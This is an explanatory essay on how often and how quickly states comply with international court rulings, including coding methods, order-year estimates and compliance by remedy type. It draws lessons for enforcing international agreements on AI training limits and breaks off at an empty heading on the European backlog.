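# What compliance with international court rulings predicts for enforcing AI agreements

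## International courts, their remedies and the question for AI agreements

States create international courts by treaty to decide disputes under international law. The courts' judgments bind the states that took part in the case, but no police force enforces them. States still obey many of them. Over the past two decades, lawyers and political scientists have collected data on which orders governments carry out, how long they take and what seems to affect compliance. These data are relevant to how a state would respond if a tribunal ruled that it had broken a binding commitment on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). No tribunal has yet ruled on such a breach, so the evidence has to come from other disputes, such as those over borders, tariffs and the treatment of prisoners.

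### Consent

An international court can decide a case against a state only if that state has consented, whereas a person sued at home has to answer the lawsuit. One judge, in an opinion attached to an International Court of Justice (1996) judgment, called this consent "a cornerstone of international justice". The International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the main court of the United Nations. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Handbook on accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2014), which seven governments wrote together to encourage wider use of the court, lists four ways a state can consent to its jurisdiction.

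Two states already in dispute can sign a special agreement that defines the scope of the dispute and refers it to a particular court, according to ELAC (2023), an Oxford institute that studies law and armed conflict. A state can join a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about that treaty to the International Court of Justice (ICJ). It can declare in advance that it accepts the ICJ's jurisdiction over legal disputes in general, though only towards states that have accepted the same obligation. It can also consent after another state files a case against it. The Republic of the Congo filed a case against France in December 2002, and France consented the following April. According to the ICJ, this was the first time a state had used the court's rule for such cases.

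France knew which case it was accepting, but a state that joins a treaty with a disputes clause consents years before it knows who will sue or over what. A later government may then face a judgment it would never have agreed to risk. States can also withdraw general declarations. Australia's, in the United Nations register, lasts only until Australia gives notice. The same register shows no declaration in force for China or for the United States, which ended its own in the 1980s. An AI agreement between those two countries would therefore need its own disputes clause for either to take the other to the ICJ without fresh consent.

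### Five courts without police

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) sits in The Hague. The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect its 15 judges for nine-year terms. The court hears only cases between states, and its judgments cannot be appealed. Until it gives a final judgment, it can order provisional measures, which are binding and protect the rights in dispute. By 2014 the court had given more than 110 judgments, many of them on land and sea boundaries.

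The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, works on a larger scale, giving hundreds of judgments a year (Stiansen 2019, *Online Appendix for Directing Compliance?*). Since 1998, every state in the European Convention on Human Rights has had to let individuals bring complaints there. The Committee of Ministers supervises how states respond to the judgments. According to the Council of Europe's *The supervision process*, the committee consists of representatives of the organisation's 46 member governments.

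The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, in San José, Costa Rica, hears far fewer cases, most of them against Latin American states. Victims complain first to a separate commission, which looks for a settlement and can pass unresolved cases to the court. The court can hear cases only against states that have joined the American Convention on Human Rights and separately accepted the court's jurisdiction. Paraguay joined in 1989 but did not accept the court's jurisdiction until 1993.

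In the dispute system of the World Trade Organization (WTO), one member government complains about another's tariff, subsidy or other trade measure, and a panel of experts decides whether the measure breaks the trade agreements. Governments consent to this system by joining the WTO. The system's appeal body stopped working in December 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments. Since then, a losing government has been able to stall a ruling by appealing, because the body has no members to hear the case.

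The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, comes closest to a domestic court. Here too, states accept the court's jurisdiction by becoming members, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can sue a government that breaks EU law. National judges can also send the court questions about EU law and then apply the answers in their own judgments, which domestic authorities enforce.

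None of the five courts can force a government to comply. That would take an international police force, which states have never agreed to create, since they would have to staff and fund it and it would act against them. The courts' treaties provide milder measures. The winner of an ICJ case can turn to the Security Council, where five countries hold a veto. The Inter-American Court can notify the General Assembly of the Organization of American States. Inside Climate News' *International Court Issues First-Ever Decision Enforcing the Right to a Healthy Environment* explains that the Assembly can then apply political pressure. A WTO winner can seek permission to retaliate against the loser's trade, and the EU court can impose fines. In their handbook, the seven governments write of the ICJ that "States usually make every effort to comply", but they were promoting the court and give no figures.

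When the losing party is the government, domestic courts are more like international courts than they seem. A judge can send bailiffs to a debtor's house, but a judge who orders a health ministry to act has to rely on the ministry to comply.

### What a court can order

A remedy is what a court orders a state to do after finding a breach. The simplest is monetary, where the state must pay damages or the other side's legal costs. A symbolic remedy requires the state to acknowledge what it did, for example by apologising or publishing the judgment. Restitution means putting things back as they were. In 1995 the European court found that Greece had to return land it had wrongly taken, and in 2004 it ordered Georgia to release a man from unlawful detention. A structural remedy is an order to change laws, institutions or practices so that the breach does not recur. Courts that deal with killings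 and torture may also order the state to investigate and prosecute the people responsible, and to provide services such as medical care to the victims.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights often orders most of these at once. Sandholtz and Albertoni's *Choosing Remedies* (2024) classified every remedy the court had ordered up to 2020 and found an average of 6.5 per judgment, and as many as 17. Its worked example is *Case of Goiburú et al. v. Paraguay* (2006). In the 1970s, agents of Alfredo Stroessner's dictatorship detained and tortured Agustín Goiburú, a doctor who had founded an opposition party, and three other men. Their families never saw them again. Paraguay admitted part of its responsibility. *Choosing Remedies* counts eleven remedies in the judgment, three of them payments.

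| What Paraguay had to do | Kind of remedy | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the families for financial loss, for suffering and for legal costs | Monetary | One year |
| Hold a public ceremony acknowledging responsibility | Symbolic | Six months |
| Publish parts of the judgment in the official gazette and a national newspaper | Symbolic | Six months |
| Build a monument to the four men in Asunción | Symbolic | One year |
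| Give the relatives free medical and psychological treatment | Services | At once, for as long as necessary |
| Search for the men's remains and return them to the families | Executive action | Start at once |
| Investigate the crimes and punish those responsible | Investigation and prosecution | Start at once, finish in a reasonable time |
| Train the police in human rights | Structural | A reasonable time |
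| Bring the criminal code's definitions of torture and forced disappearance into line with international law | Structural | A reasonable time |

Full restitution was impossible here, and the search for the remains was perhaps the closest thing left. The orders also fall on different people. A finance ministry can send a payment largely on its own, but changing the criminal code takes a vote in the legislature, and the prosecutions needed prosecutors, judges and, where suspects had gone abroad, the cooperation of other governments. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights set firm dates for the money, the ceremony and the monument, and left the police training and the criminal code to "a reasonable time". Paraguay's compliance therefore has to be judged separately for each of the eleven orders. Two years later it had still not complied with some of them, and the court was demanding a detailed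 report on those outstanding.

### Why the European court left the choice to the state

If the four men had disappeared in Europe, the judgment would have ordered much less. For most of its history, the European court only found the violation and awarded money. The government then worked out what else it had to do, and the Committee of Ministers checked the result.

The treaties are part of the reason. The European Convention mentions only compensation, which it calls "just satisfaction", whereas the American Convention tells its court to rule that the consequences of a violation be remedied. *The execution of judgments of the European Court of Human Rights* (2008), a Council of Europe study, explains that the European drafters expected a state that accepted the court's jurisdiction to carry out its judgments spontaneously and in good faith. They therefore provided only for a state that could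 not do so, for practical reasons or because of its domestic law. The state's duty has always gone beyond compensation. The Council of Europe's *CM recommendation on efficient domestic capacity for the rapid execution of judgments* also requires steps to end the violation and undo its effects for the applicant, and wider measures to prevent similar cases, but the state "remains free to choose the means". This freedom makes sense because a justice ministry usually knows better than a judge in Strasbourg which part of its own code caused the violation.

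Antkowiak (2011) argues in *An Emerging Mandate for International Courts* that the European judges worried too much about their credibility and authority, and kept their orders modest to protect them. He is hardly neutral, since he once worked as a senior attorney at the Inter-American Court and wants other courts to copy it. Sandholtz and Albertoni point instead to the Inter-American Court's cases, which from the start involved torture, disappearances and unpunished killers, and for which money was plainly not enough.

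The treaty wording cannot be the whole explanation, because the European court began to change course in 2004 without any amendment to its article on remedies. That year, in a case about lost property that affected nearly 80,000 people, it told Poland to adopt legal and administrative measures to compensate all of them. The legal scholars Donald and Speck attribute the shift to states' failure to implement earlier judgments, which suggests that the court had become less willing to assume states would comply in good faith. Specific orders still remained rare. Only 79 of the 18,975 judgments in Stiansen's data, which run to June 2016, specified a measure for the individual applicant. Orders for general reforms were more common but still exceptional.

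### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance means that a state does all or part of what a ruling or treaty requires. Effectiveness is how much the ruling or treaty changes what the state would otherwise have done. If a court orders a state to do what it was going to do anyway, the state complies fully, but the order has no effect.

The Peruvian town of La Oroya shows that a state can carry out parts of a court's orders without solving the problem they address. The town's metal smelter, which private companies ran for most of its history, polluted the air with lead, arsenic and sulphur dioxide. In May 2006 Peru's Constitutional Court gave the health ministry thirty days to act on several orders, including to assess the air so that plans to improve it could follow, and to declare alerts when pollution became dangerous. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights reviewed the results in a 2023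 judgment. Peru had produced the assessment and an action plan with eight objectives and 23 goals. But the alerts began only in August 2008, and four years later sulphur dioxide passed emergency levels without triggering one. In 2022 the air still failed both Peruvian and World Health Organization standards.

Whether a state has complied with a court order can depend on whether the order requires an act or a result. Peru wrote a plan in response to an earlier order on air pollution in La Oroya, but the air remained bad. The Inter-American judges read that order as requiring cleaner air and held that Peru had not complied. Their own remedies did not settle whether Peru had to achieve a result or only take certain steps. They ordered Peru to measure the pollution and draw up a plan to repair the damage. A note on the judgment in the *American Journal of International Law*, *Case of the Inhabitants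 of La Oroya v. Peru* (2025), argues that they should have required Peru at least to try to restore the conditions that existed before the pollution, given how little its past efforts had achieved.

A court can also help resolve a dispute without issuing a judgment, which leaves no compliance to measure. Ecuador took Colombia to the ICJ over aerial herbicide spraying, and the two settled before judgment. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs handbook, both acknowledged that agreement would have been difficult, if not impossible, without the court. This may have been diplomatic courtesy, but if they meant it, a count of obeyed judgments would miss a case in which the court made a difference.

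AI agreements raise these problems acutely. Private companies build most of the leading models, so a government that promised restraint would have to control those companies, much as Peru had to control a smelter. If it agreed to limit the size of training runs, the computations that produce AI models, it could comply without changing anything if the limit was higher than its companies had planned to go. If it broke a limit that did constrain them, it might benefit within months, and the harm might be irreparable by the time a tribunal ruled. No higher authority could force the United States or China to stop. A government deciding whether to accept limits would want to know what its rivals would do if they were found to have cheated.

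## How compliance is measured and why headline rates mislead

A government that wants to know whether its rivals would obey a tribunal might start with a compliance rate, the share of a court's orders that states have carried out. *Compliance with the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* (Pérez-Liñán, Schenoni and colleagues, 2019) puts the rate of full compliance at about a third of the 1,782 remedies the court had ordered by the end of 2018. The rate is low partly because some of the outstanding orders were only months old. The count also leaves out every dispute that never reached a judgment.

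### Who decides that a state has complied

Researchers usually code each order as full compliance, partial compliance or none. In 2016 the Inter-American Court ordered Ecuador to compensate four foreigners whom police had arrested in a drug operation and who had injuries consistent with torture. By 2019 Ecuador still owed money to some of them, and the court recorded partial compliance. *The Price of Justice* (Haglund and Parente, 2025), which describes the case, counts only full payment as compliance. It follows 407 damages orders up to December 2023 and finds full compliance with 62.7%, partial compliance with 13.5% and none with 23.8%. Counting partial payment as a success would have raised the compliance rate to 76%.

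The judges of the Inter-American Court declare whether a state has complied, in reports based on information from the state and the victims. They generally do not accept that a state has paid until both sides agree, which makes the record careful but slow. Haglund and Parente searched the reports for the year of each payment and found that the declaration came 1.74 years later on average. The 2019 count used the dates of the declarations, so it measured how long the court took to confirm compliance, as Pérez-Liñán and colleagues acknowledge. If the judges reviewed their cases more often, states would appear to comply sooner even if their behavior stayed the same.

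Researchers have less information about compliance at the ICJ. Llamzon (2007), in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice*, quotes Judge Jennings's complaint that the court publishes its work up to the judgment "in lavish detail", but that it is hard to find out what happens afterwards. Llamzon examined judgments where the winning state alleged non-compliance.

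For trade disputes, Davis (2016), in *Deterring Disputes*, relied on the complaining side's account. She coded whether the United States government's annual reports on foreign trade barriers described any improvement. Officials might exaggerate their successes to Congress, as Davis admits, although the exporters concerned would know whether a barrier had been removed. Because such different people judge compliance, rates from different courts are hard to compare.

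### The snapshot

Most studies of the Inter-American Court use what Pérez-Liñán and colleagues call a snapshot. The researcher picks a date, counts the orders that states have carried out by then and divides by all the orders issued. An order from last month counts as much as one from twenty years ago. Of the 930 remedies the court ordered from 1989 to 2010, states had fully carried out 30% by the end of 2010. Leaving out the orders from the last three years raises the figure to 41%.

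A court that is getting busier will look worse on this measure, because a larger share of its orders are recent. The Inter-American Court decided an average of 1.3 cases a year up to 2000 and 12.3 a year from 2001 to 2018.

The snapshot can also rank states wrongly. Pérez-Liñán and colleagues show this with three imaginary states that each have two orders to carry out.

| | State A | State B | State C |
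|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the ruling | 2002 | 2003 | 2009 |
| Years in which it carried out the two orders | 2008, 2009 | 2009, 2015 | 2010, 2012 |
| Snapshot rate at the end of 2010 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Orders carried out ÷ order-years, by 2010 | 2 ÷ 15 | 1 ÷ 15 | 1 ÷ 4 |
| Annual probability of compliance | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.25 |
| Expected time to compliance | 7.5 years | 15 years | 4 years |
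| Average time it really took | 7.5 years | 10 years | 3 years |

In the 2010 snapshot, State A has a perfect record and State C looks no better than State B. But State C carried out its first order within about a year, while State A took six years to carry out its first and seven to carry out its second. State A scores well only because its ruling was old enough that the state had finished complying by then.

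### Counting in order-years

The lower half of the table uses a different unit, the order-year, which is one order observed for one year. The count starts with the year of the ruling and stops when the state complies or the study ends. State A's first order was open in seven calendar years and its second in eight, which makes 15 order-years. It complied twice in that time, so its annual probability of compliance was 2/15, or 0.133. The inverse gives an expected time to compliance of 7.5 years.

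An order that is still open adds years to the denominator without adding anything to the numerator. State B's second order had been open for eight years by 2010, and those years lower its estimated compliance rate even though nobody yet knew when, or whether, it would comply. The method ranks the three states correctly. It estimated that State B would take 15 years on average to comply, when the actual average was 10, but an estimate from two orders can't be very precise.

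Pérez-Liñán and colleagues applied the method to 1,782 orders from the real court, which gave 13,327 order-years. After adjusting for the type of remedy, the time since the ruling and differences between countries and cases, they estimated that in an average year the court had a 13% chance of finding some compliance with an order and a 9% chance of finding full compliance. The expected time is about 8 years for some compliance and 11 years for full compliance. *Compliance in Time* (Pérez-Liñán, Schenoni and Morrison, 2023) later proposed using the yearly chance and the expected time to tell orders that states carry out promptly from those that drag on.

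A yearly chance also gives the chance of compliance by any later date. If the chance is *h* every year, an order stays open through one year with probability 1 − *h*, and through *t* years with probability (1 − *h*)^*t*. The chance that the state has complied by year *t* is therefore

1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*

At 9% a year, the chance of full compliance within five years is 1 − 0.91^5, or about 38%. Within ten years it is 61%. The chance passes 50% in the eighth year, but the average time to compliance is 11 years because a few orders stay open for decades.

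The yearly chance of full compliance peaked at about 18% in the third year after a ruling and had fallen to about 8% after a decade. A calculation can allow for this by multiplying together each year's own chance that a case stays open, instead of using 0.91 for every year. The timing of the peak is uncertain. The third-year estimate comes from a flexible curve, chosen because it fitted the raw data better than a simpler one that would have put the peak in year six. States also probably acted somewhat earlier than the estimate suggests, because the court declares compliance with a lag.

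Some of the later decline may come from governments losing interest, but states also tend to deal with the easy orders first, so those left after ten years are the hard ones. The statistical adjustments should correct for some of this effect, though probably not all of it.

Before any adjustment, the expected time to some degree of compliance is 6 years for Ecuador and 240 for Venezuela, which renounced the American Convention in 2012. An expected time as long as Venezuela's means only that compliance is very unlikely, and is not a forecast of when it will happen. Contesse (2024), in *Implementation of Human Rights Judgments in Latin America*, argues that a state's attitude towards compliance reveals more about timing than quantitative analysis does. He is surely right about Venezuela, but attitudes are harder to compare across 22 countries and three decades.

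### Which disputes reach a judgment

A better measure of time does not correct for selection effects, which are distortions that arise because the cases observed are not a random sample of all disputes or breaches. States, lawyers and judges all help choose the cases that researchers later count.

States choose which courts to accept. By 2005, according to Llamzon, 66 of the 191 states that could accept the ICJ's general jurisdiction had done so, most with strong reservations. The Philippines, for example, excluded any dispute it considered essentially a domestic matter. If the states that accept a court are the ones most willing to obey it, their record is weak evidence of how other states would behave.

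Shigeru Oda, an ICJ judge for more than 25 years, thought compliance depended mainly on whether both states had agreed to bring the particular dispute to the court. He expected states to resist when they had been sued under an old treaty or declaration. Llamzon tested this on final judgments issued after the United States defied the court in a case Nicaragua brought in the 1980s, and found that how a case reached the court predicted compliance poorly. This is encouraging for treaties with a disputes clause, since consent given years earlier seems to count for something, but it cannot show how states that never consented would behave.

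The parties' choices about which disputes to bring and which to settle can distort the compliance rate in either direction. Compliance will look too good if governments sue only when they expect the loser to give way, and too bad if the easy disputes settle early and leave the court with the hard ones. Davis notes that most WTO complaints end before a ruling, and the cases that go forward have included bitter fights over aircraft subsidies and food safety. She argues that domestic industries push governments to file hard cases.

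Davis tried to get around the problem by starting with disputes that might have gone to the WTO, whether or not they did. She listed the trade barriers that the United States government had complained about from 1995 to 2004 in nine of its main trading partners. Some had led to WTO complaints and others only to talks. Filing a complaint made a policy change more likely than negotiation alone did. Her comparison includes disputes that a list of rulings leaves out, but it is not an experiment, because the American government chose which barriers to take to the WTO.

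Judges also affect the rate through what they order. Haglund and Parente point to evidence that international courts take account of a state's ability and willingness to comply. Antkowiak complained that the European judges kept their orders modest to protect their authority. A court that avoids orders likely to be defied will have a high compliance rate, but nobody will learn how states would have responded to harder orders. The Inter-American Court moved toward harder orders. Most of its orders up to 2000 were for money, but only about a third have been since then. States comply with orders to pay money more readily than with most other remedies, so the court's overall rate could have fallen even if every state had complied with each kind of order as often as before.

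### Management or enforcement

The same problem shaped an older argument about why states keep treaties. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) held that states tend to comply and that deliberate breaches are rare. They offered this as a working assumption because they thought no one could measure the overall level of compliance. In their example, Iraq had invaded Iran and Kuwait but had never crossed the borders of Turkey, Jordan or Saudi Arabia, and it is unclear how many acts of compliance that should count as.

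Their case for the assumption starts with government officials, who have little time to reweigh the pros and cons of every commitment and so usually follow the existing rule. Officials also helped negotiate many of the rules, shaping them to suit their country's interests, and most believe that treaties are binding.

Chayes and Chayes trace most apparent breaches to unclear wording, lack of capacity and the time that social and economic change takes. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences required certain radars to be on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably allowed, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the border. Chayes and Chayes regard this as the one clear violation among the many that the United States alleged.

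Capacity matters less when a government only has to restrain itself. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but one that promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30% has to control power stations and drivers, and it may lack the inspectors or the money. On this view, often called the management approach, the best response to a breach is usually to clarify the rule, help the state and make its conduct more visible, because punishment is costly and seldom useful.

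Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but thought it proved little, because states can choose treaties they will have no trouble keeping. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She goes to fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, hears equally few wrong notes and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

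On this argument, the important feature of a treaty is its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. Deeper treaties bring larger gains, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the gains. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that each start with tariffs of 100% and punish cheating by raising tariffs for a time. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a punishment lasting two periods. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact numbers come from the model's assumptions, but the link between depth and punishment does not depend on them.

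Their evidence is that many of the treaties states kept required little of them. SALT I, a nuclear agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, froze land-based missile launchers at a time when the Americans were building none. Its successor, SALT II, left room for nuclear weapons to increase by 50% to 70%. States made most of their cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals before they ratified the Montreal Protocol, which required them. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and its members cheated. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded the 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. Neither vague wording nor lack of capacity explains these violations.

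For more than twenty years, oil tanker crews largely ignored limits on dumping oil at sea. A 1978 agreement required special ballast tanks instead, and owners complied almost perfectly. This was supposed to be a success for the management approach, and the tanks were easier to check, as the management school would expect. But ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day, and Downs and colleagues think inspection would have achieved little without that threat.

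Some facts fit their argument badly. The START treaty required deep cuts, including 40% of the nuclear warheads it covered, but had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the treaty may have required less of a sacrifice than it seemed. They also concede that new technology, changing prices and political transitions have done more for compliance than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. But governments can write penalties into a treaty more easily than they can bring about such changes.

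The two sides agree more than their labels suggest. Chayes and Chayes observe that states may refuse strict rules if they doubt that others will comply, which is largely why Downs and colleagues expect treaties to be shallow. Chayes and Chayes also mention that the whale population crashed because the whaling convention's quotas were too high, even though members kept fully to them. Conversely, Palacios Zuloaga, in *The Riddle of Compliance with the Inter-American Court of Human Rights*, surveyed people who had brought cases there and found that campaigners could use a judgment to good effect even when the state did nothing to comply.

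The criticism about depth is the more important one for AI. A limit on training runs that stopped companies from building the models they had planned would be a deep commitment, and the good record of compliance with shallow treaties is weak evidence that states would keep it.

### Do treaties bind, or do only the willing sign?

To separate a treaty's effect from differences between the states that join and those that don't, researchers need to compare members with similar states that stayed out. The best-known attempt concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, which bars states that accept it from restricting payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. In yearly data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, states that had accepted the article restricted payments 26% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. After allowing for economic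 conditions, the political scientist Beth Simmons found in 2000 that acceptance made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, looked at what states did before they signed. The share restricting payments fell from 70% to 31%, beginning about four years before signature. The Fund encouraged this, since it usually urged governments to lift restrictions first and to sign afterwards. Perhaps, then, governments that already favoured open markets were the ones that signed, and the signature changed little.

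Nobody can measure a government's commitment to open markets directly, so von Stein modeled it indirectly. One equation predicted which states would sign, and two others predicted restrictions among signatories and non-signatories. She then checked whether the unexplained variation in signing was related to the unexplained variation in restrictions, and found that among signatories, the unmeasured factors that made a state more likely to sign also made it less likely to restrict payments. After accounting for this, she found that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a state had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. Selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the effect found by the standard method.

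Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract states that intend to comply and constrain them when they are later tempted to violate it. A government that lifts restrictions before signing may also be doing so to prepare for the obligation, in which case the treaty is partly the cause.

They also objected that one of von Stein's variables marked the years after a state had signed. It therefore predicted signature perfectly, which makes estimates from her type of model unreliable. When they added the correction for selection to her model, the effect in the first year fell only from 13.7 to 9.8 percentage points. Much of the gap between her result and the original one came from other choices, especially how to allow for the passage of time. They then used matching, which compares each signatory with non-signatories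 that resemble it, and found an effect close to the original estimate from 2000. But matching cannot account for traits that researchers are unable to measure, such as the one that concerned von Stein.

The exchange does not settle how large the effect is. Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009) also used matching and found that the effect of signing Article VIII depended on whether the government had since moved to the left or the right. A signature may therefore predict the signing government's compliance better than its successor's.

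## Which remedies states carry out

How soon a state complies depends heavily on what the court orders. The best evidence comes from the Inter-American Court, because a single judgment may require the same government to make a payment, apologise, pass a law and carry out a prosecution in response to the same events. Several researchers have tracked compliance with each order separately, and all found that states pay and apologise much more readily than they change laws or punish officials.

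### Rates by type of order

*Do States comply with the compulsory judgments of the Inter-American Court* (Gonzalez-Salzberg, 2014) covers five common kinds of order and reports which ones states had fully carried out by mid-2013. The table compares its results with those of *A comparison of the European and Inter-American Courts of Human Rights* (Hawkins and Jacoby, 2010), Hillebrecht's book *Domestic Politics and International Human Rights Tribunals* (2014) and the 2023 paper by Pérez-Liñán and colleagues.

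| | Hawkins and Jacoby | Hillebrecht | Gonzalez-Salzberg | Pérez-Liñán and colleagues (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders studied | 703 | 359, in 36 cases | 330, in 112 judgments | – |
| Period | 1996–2010 | 2001–2008 | Judgments from 1989 to mid-2011, status at mid-2013 | – |
| Payment | 40–43% | 55% | 65% | 64.2% |
| Apology | 40–43% | Over 50% for symbolic orders | 73% | – |
| Publication of the judgment | – | Over 50% for symbolic orders | 80% | – |
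| Changing laws or preventing repetition | 7–19% | 23% | 31% | 29.8% |
| Medical care and other rehabilitation | – | – | – | 17% |
| Investigating and punishing those responsible | 7–19% | 14% | 3% | 10.7% |

Each range for Hawkins and Jacoby combines two kinds of order. Haglund and Parente, who quote the 2023 rates, do not give the sample behind them. They also report Hillebrecht's results differently from Pérez-Liñán and colleagues, whose 2019 report gives 14% for retrials and non-repetition combined. Compliance rates vary between studies, partly because a count taken on one date depends on how old the orders are, but in all of them states comply more often with orders to pay than with orders to prosecute.

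Gonzalez-Salzberg's 3% figure for prosecution, if anything, overstates compliance. Of 72 orders to investigate and punish, the court had declared two fulfilled, and only one of those, *Castillo Páez* against Peru, ended in a conviction. In the other, a privacy case called *Escher* against Brazil, the court accepted that the time limit for prosecution had run out.

Counting partial compliance narrows the gap a little. Gonzalez-Salzberg treated a prosecution order as partly fulfilled if the state had punished at least one person after the ruling, which was true of another 20 orders. States had punished nobody under the remaining 50, or 69% of all prosecution orders, but had paid nothing under only 6% of the compensation orders.

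Compliance with all five kinds of order was higher than in Gonzalez-Salzberg's earlier count, which stopped at the end of 2008. Compliance with orders to publish rose most, from 61% to 80%, while compliance with orders to change the law rose from 21% to 31%. Gonzalez-Salzberg attributes the rise to a better attitude among governments, though some of it may be because states had had more time to carry out the older orders.

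The 2019 report by Pérez-Liñán and colleagues deals with the age of orders by estimating how long each kind takes.

| Type of order | Share of all orders | Expected years to first sign of compliance | Expected years to full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaying the court's fund for victims' legal expenses | 3% | 4 | 4 |
| Legal costs | 13% | 5 | 6 |
| Damages | 17% | 5 | 7 |
| Apologies, publication and other symbolic measures | 26% | 6 | 7 |
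| Restitution | 8% | 10 | 13 |
| Preventing repetition | 16% | 15 | 24 |
| Rehabilitation | 6% | 20 | 38 |
| Investigation and punishment | 11% | 25 | 80 |

The court made its first awards in 1989, so none of its orders is eighty years old yet. Pérez-Liñán and colleagues take the longest estimates, including Venezuela's 240 years, to mean only that compliance is unlikely. If the chance of compliance stayed the same every year, within ten years states would fully pay about 79% of damages orders and complete about 35% of orders to prevent repetition and 12% of orders to punish.

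According to an essay published by E-International Relations, the orders that states neglect are the ones through which a court can do most to protect people's rights.

### Why money is easier

An order to pay specifies a sum and a recipient, and a single office in the executive can often carry it out. Haglund and Parente argue that payments therefore avoid most of the usual obstacles. The order leaves little to interpret, time limits for prosecution pose no problem, and the government usually doesn't need the agreement of a veto player. An apology is similar, since a president or minister can give one without asking the legislature.

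Most other orders depend on legislators, prosecutors or judges, as several did in *Goiburú*, and a government that respects judicial independence cannot tell judges what to decide. Huneeus (2011), in *Courts Resisting Courts*, calls the Inter-American Court unique because its remedies require action from legislatures and local courts as well as the executive. Gonzalez-Salzberg observes that even a willing government will therefore take longer to carry out these remedies.

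Some orders also require the state to act against people who can resist. In cases of killing, torture and disappearance, the suspects are often soldiers or police officers, and the Inter-American Court has held that amnesties, time limits and pardons cannot protect them. A judge who follows that ruling may have to set aside a law that politicians passed to shield the suspects. The public may also support the suspects, or the law that the court has ordered the state to change. Haglund and Parente mention that orders on the death penalty have faced strong public support for it.

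Finally, part of the gap may come from how the court decides that an order is complete. A payment is finished on a particular day, but police training can always go further, and it is hard to say when a state has done enough to prevent a repetition. A state that has done most of what a structural order requires may still count as non-compliant, or only partly compliant, for years.

Orders for medical and psychological care help separate these explanations. They threaten nobody powerful and seldom need a new law, yet states carry them out less often than orders to change laws or prevent repeat violations. Cost is probably not the main obstacle, because the same governments do pay damages. But providing care means finding the victims and continuing to treat them, sometimes for the rest of their lives. This suggests that orders with no end date are hard to complete even when no one opposes them,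 although none of these studies tests the explanations against one another.

An order to stop an AI training run would have a clear end, and a regulator with the right powers might be able to carry it out alone. But it would threaten powerful companies, and perhaps a military programme, so it would be harder to carry out than a payment despite being simple.

### Why some payments take two months and others twenty-one years

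States in Haglund and Parente's data took from 2 to 252 months to pay. The reasons why paying money is easier than other remedies apply to every payment, so they cannot explain this spread. Haglund and Parente compared the cases by the size of the award, the number of victims and how much sympathy the public was likely to have for the victims. They used judgments from 1989 to 2019, which gave 2,770 order-years. Their models allowed for lasting differences between countries, and most also adjusted for the quality of government and the number of payment orders the state had already received.

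States took longer to pay larger awards. Awards for suffering and other non-financial harm averaged about $380,000 when states had paid them in full and $1.39 million when states had paid nothing. In any given year, a state was 80% as likely to pay an award of $136,000 as one of $50,000. The model's coefficient applies to proportional differences in award size, and it implies that a state is about 41% less likely to pay an award ten times as large in any given year.

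The size of an award mattered less in countries that collect more tax as a share of their economy. Haglund and Parente illustrate this with the predicted chance of payment in the fifth year after a judgment. In Guatemala, where tax revenue is low, the chance drops quickly as awards grow, while in Brazil it hardly changes. But Brazil's chance is only about 10% even for small awards, so a government that can afford to pay will not necessarily do so promptly.

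The number of victims had a similar effect. A state was 76% as likely to pay in a given year when a case had three victims as when it had one. Officials have to identify and pay every recipient, which can be difficult. In the *Moiwana* case against Suriname, many people in the community had no identity documents and were not in the national register, so the court allowed them more flexible ways of proving who they were.

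Some states already have national programmes that compensate victims of past abuses. Haglund and Parente found that additional victims reduced the chance of payment more in these states than in others, although they had expected the programmes to speed up payment in large cases. They suggest that governments resist paying people whom a programme has already compensated, partly because other victims might then go to the court for more. Officials also have to work out how much each victim has already received.

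The largest differences were between types of victim. Haglund and Parente compared cases in which all the victims were female, or all were minors, with cases involving convicted or alleged criminals. In a given year, states were 3.2 times as likely to pay in the all-female cases and 6.8 times as likely in the cases with only minors. The comparison rests on 71 cases, and Haglund and Parente call it the easiest possible test of their idea. When the comparison group is all other kinds of victim, their coefficients imply smaller ratios, about 2 for the all-female cases and 3.6 for the cases with only minors.

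Ecuador paid the family of a 14-year-old girl within a year of a 2020 judgment that found the state responsible for her sexual abuse by her school's assistant principal. The award was larger than the one Ecuador owed to four foreigners arrested in a drug operation, some of whom were still waiting for their money more than two years after their own judgment. The two judgments were nearly four years apart, so other changes in between may explain the difference in payment times.

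Haglund and Parente found no significant delay in paying criminals compared with other victims once they used the full data, even though politicians can be openly hostile to unpopular victims. In 2015, for example, Peru's president, Ollanta Humala, said that the state would not pay a single sol to terrorists or their relatives, whatever the court ordered. Sympathy seems to speed payment up more than hostility slows it down, but Haglund and Parente inferred sympathy from the victims' age, sex and criminal record and did not measure public opinion.

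### The European backlog

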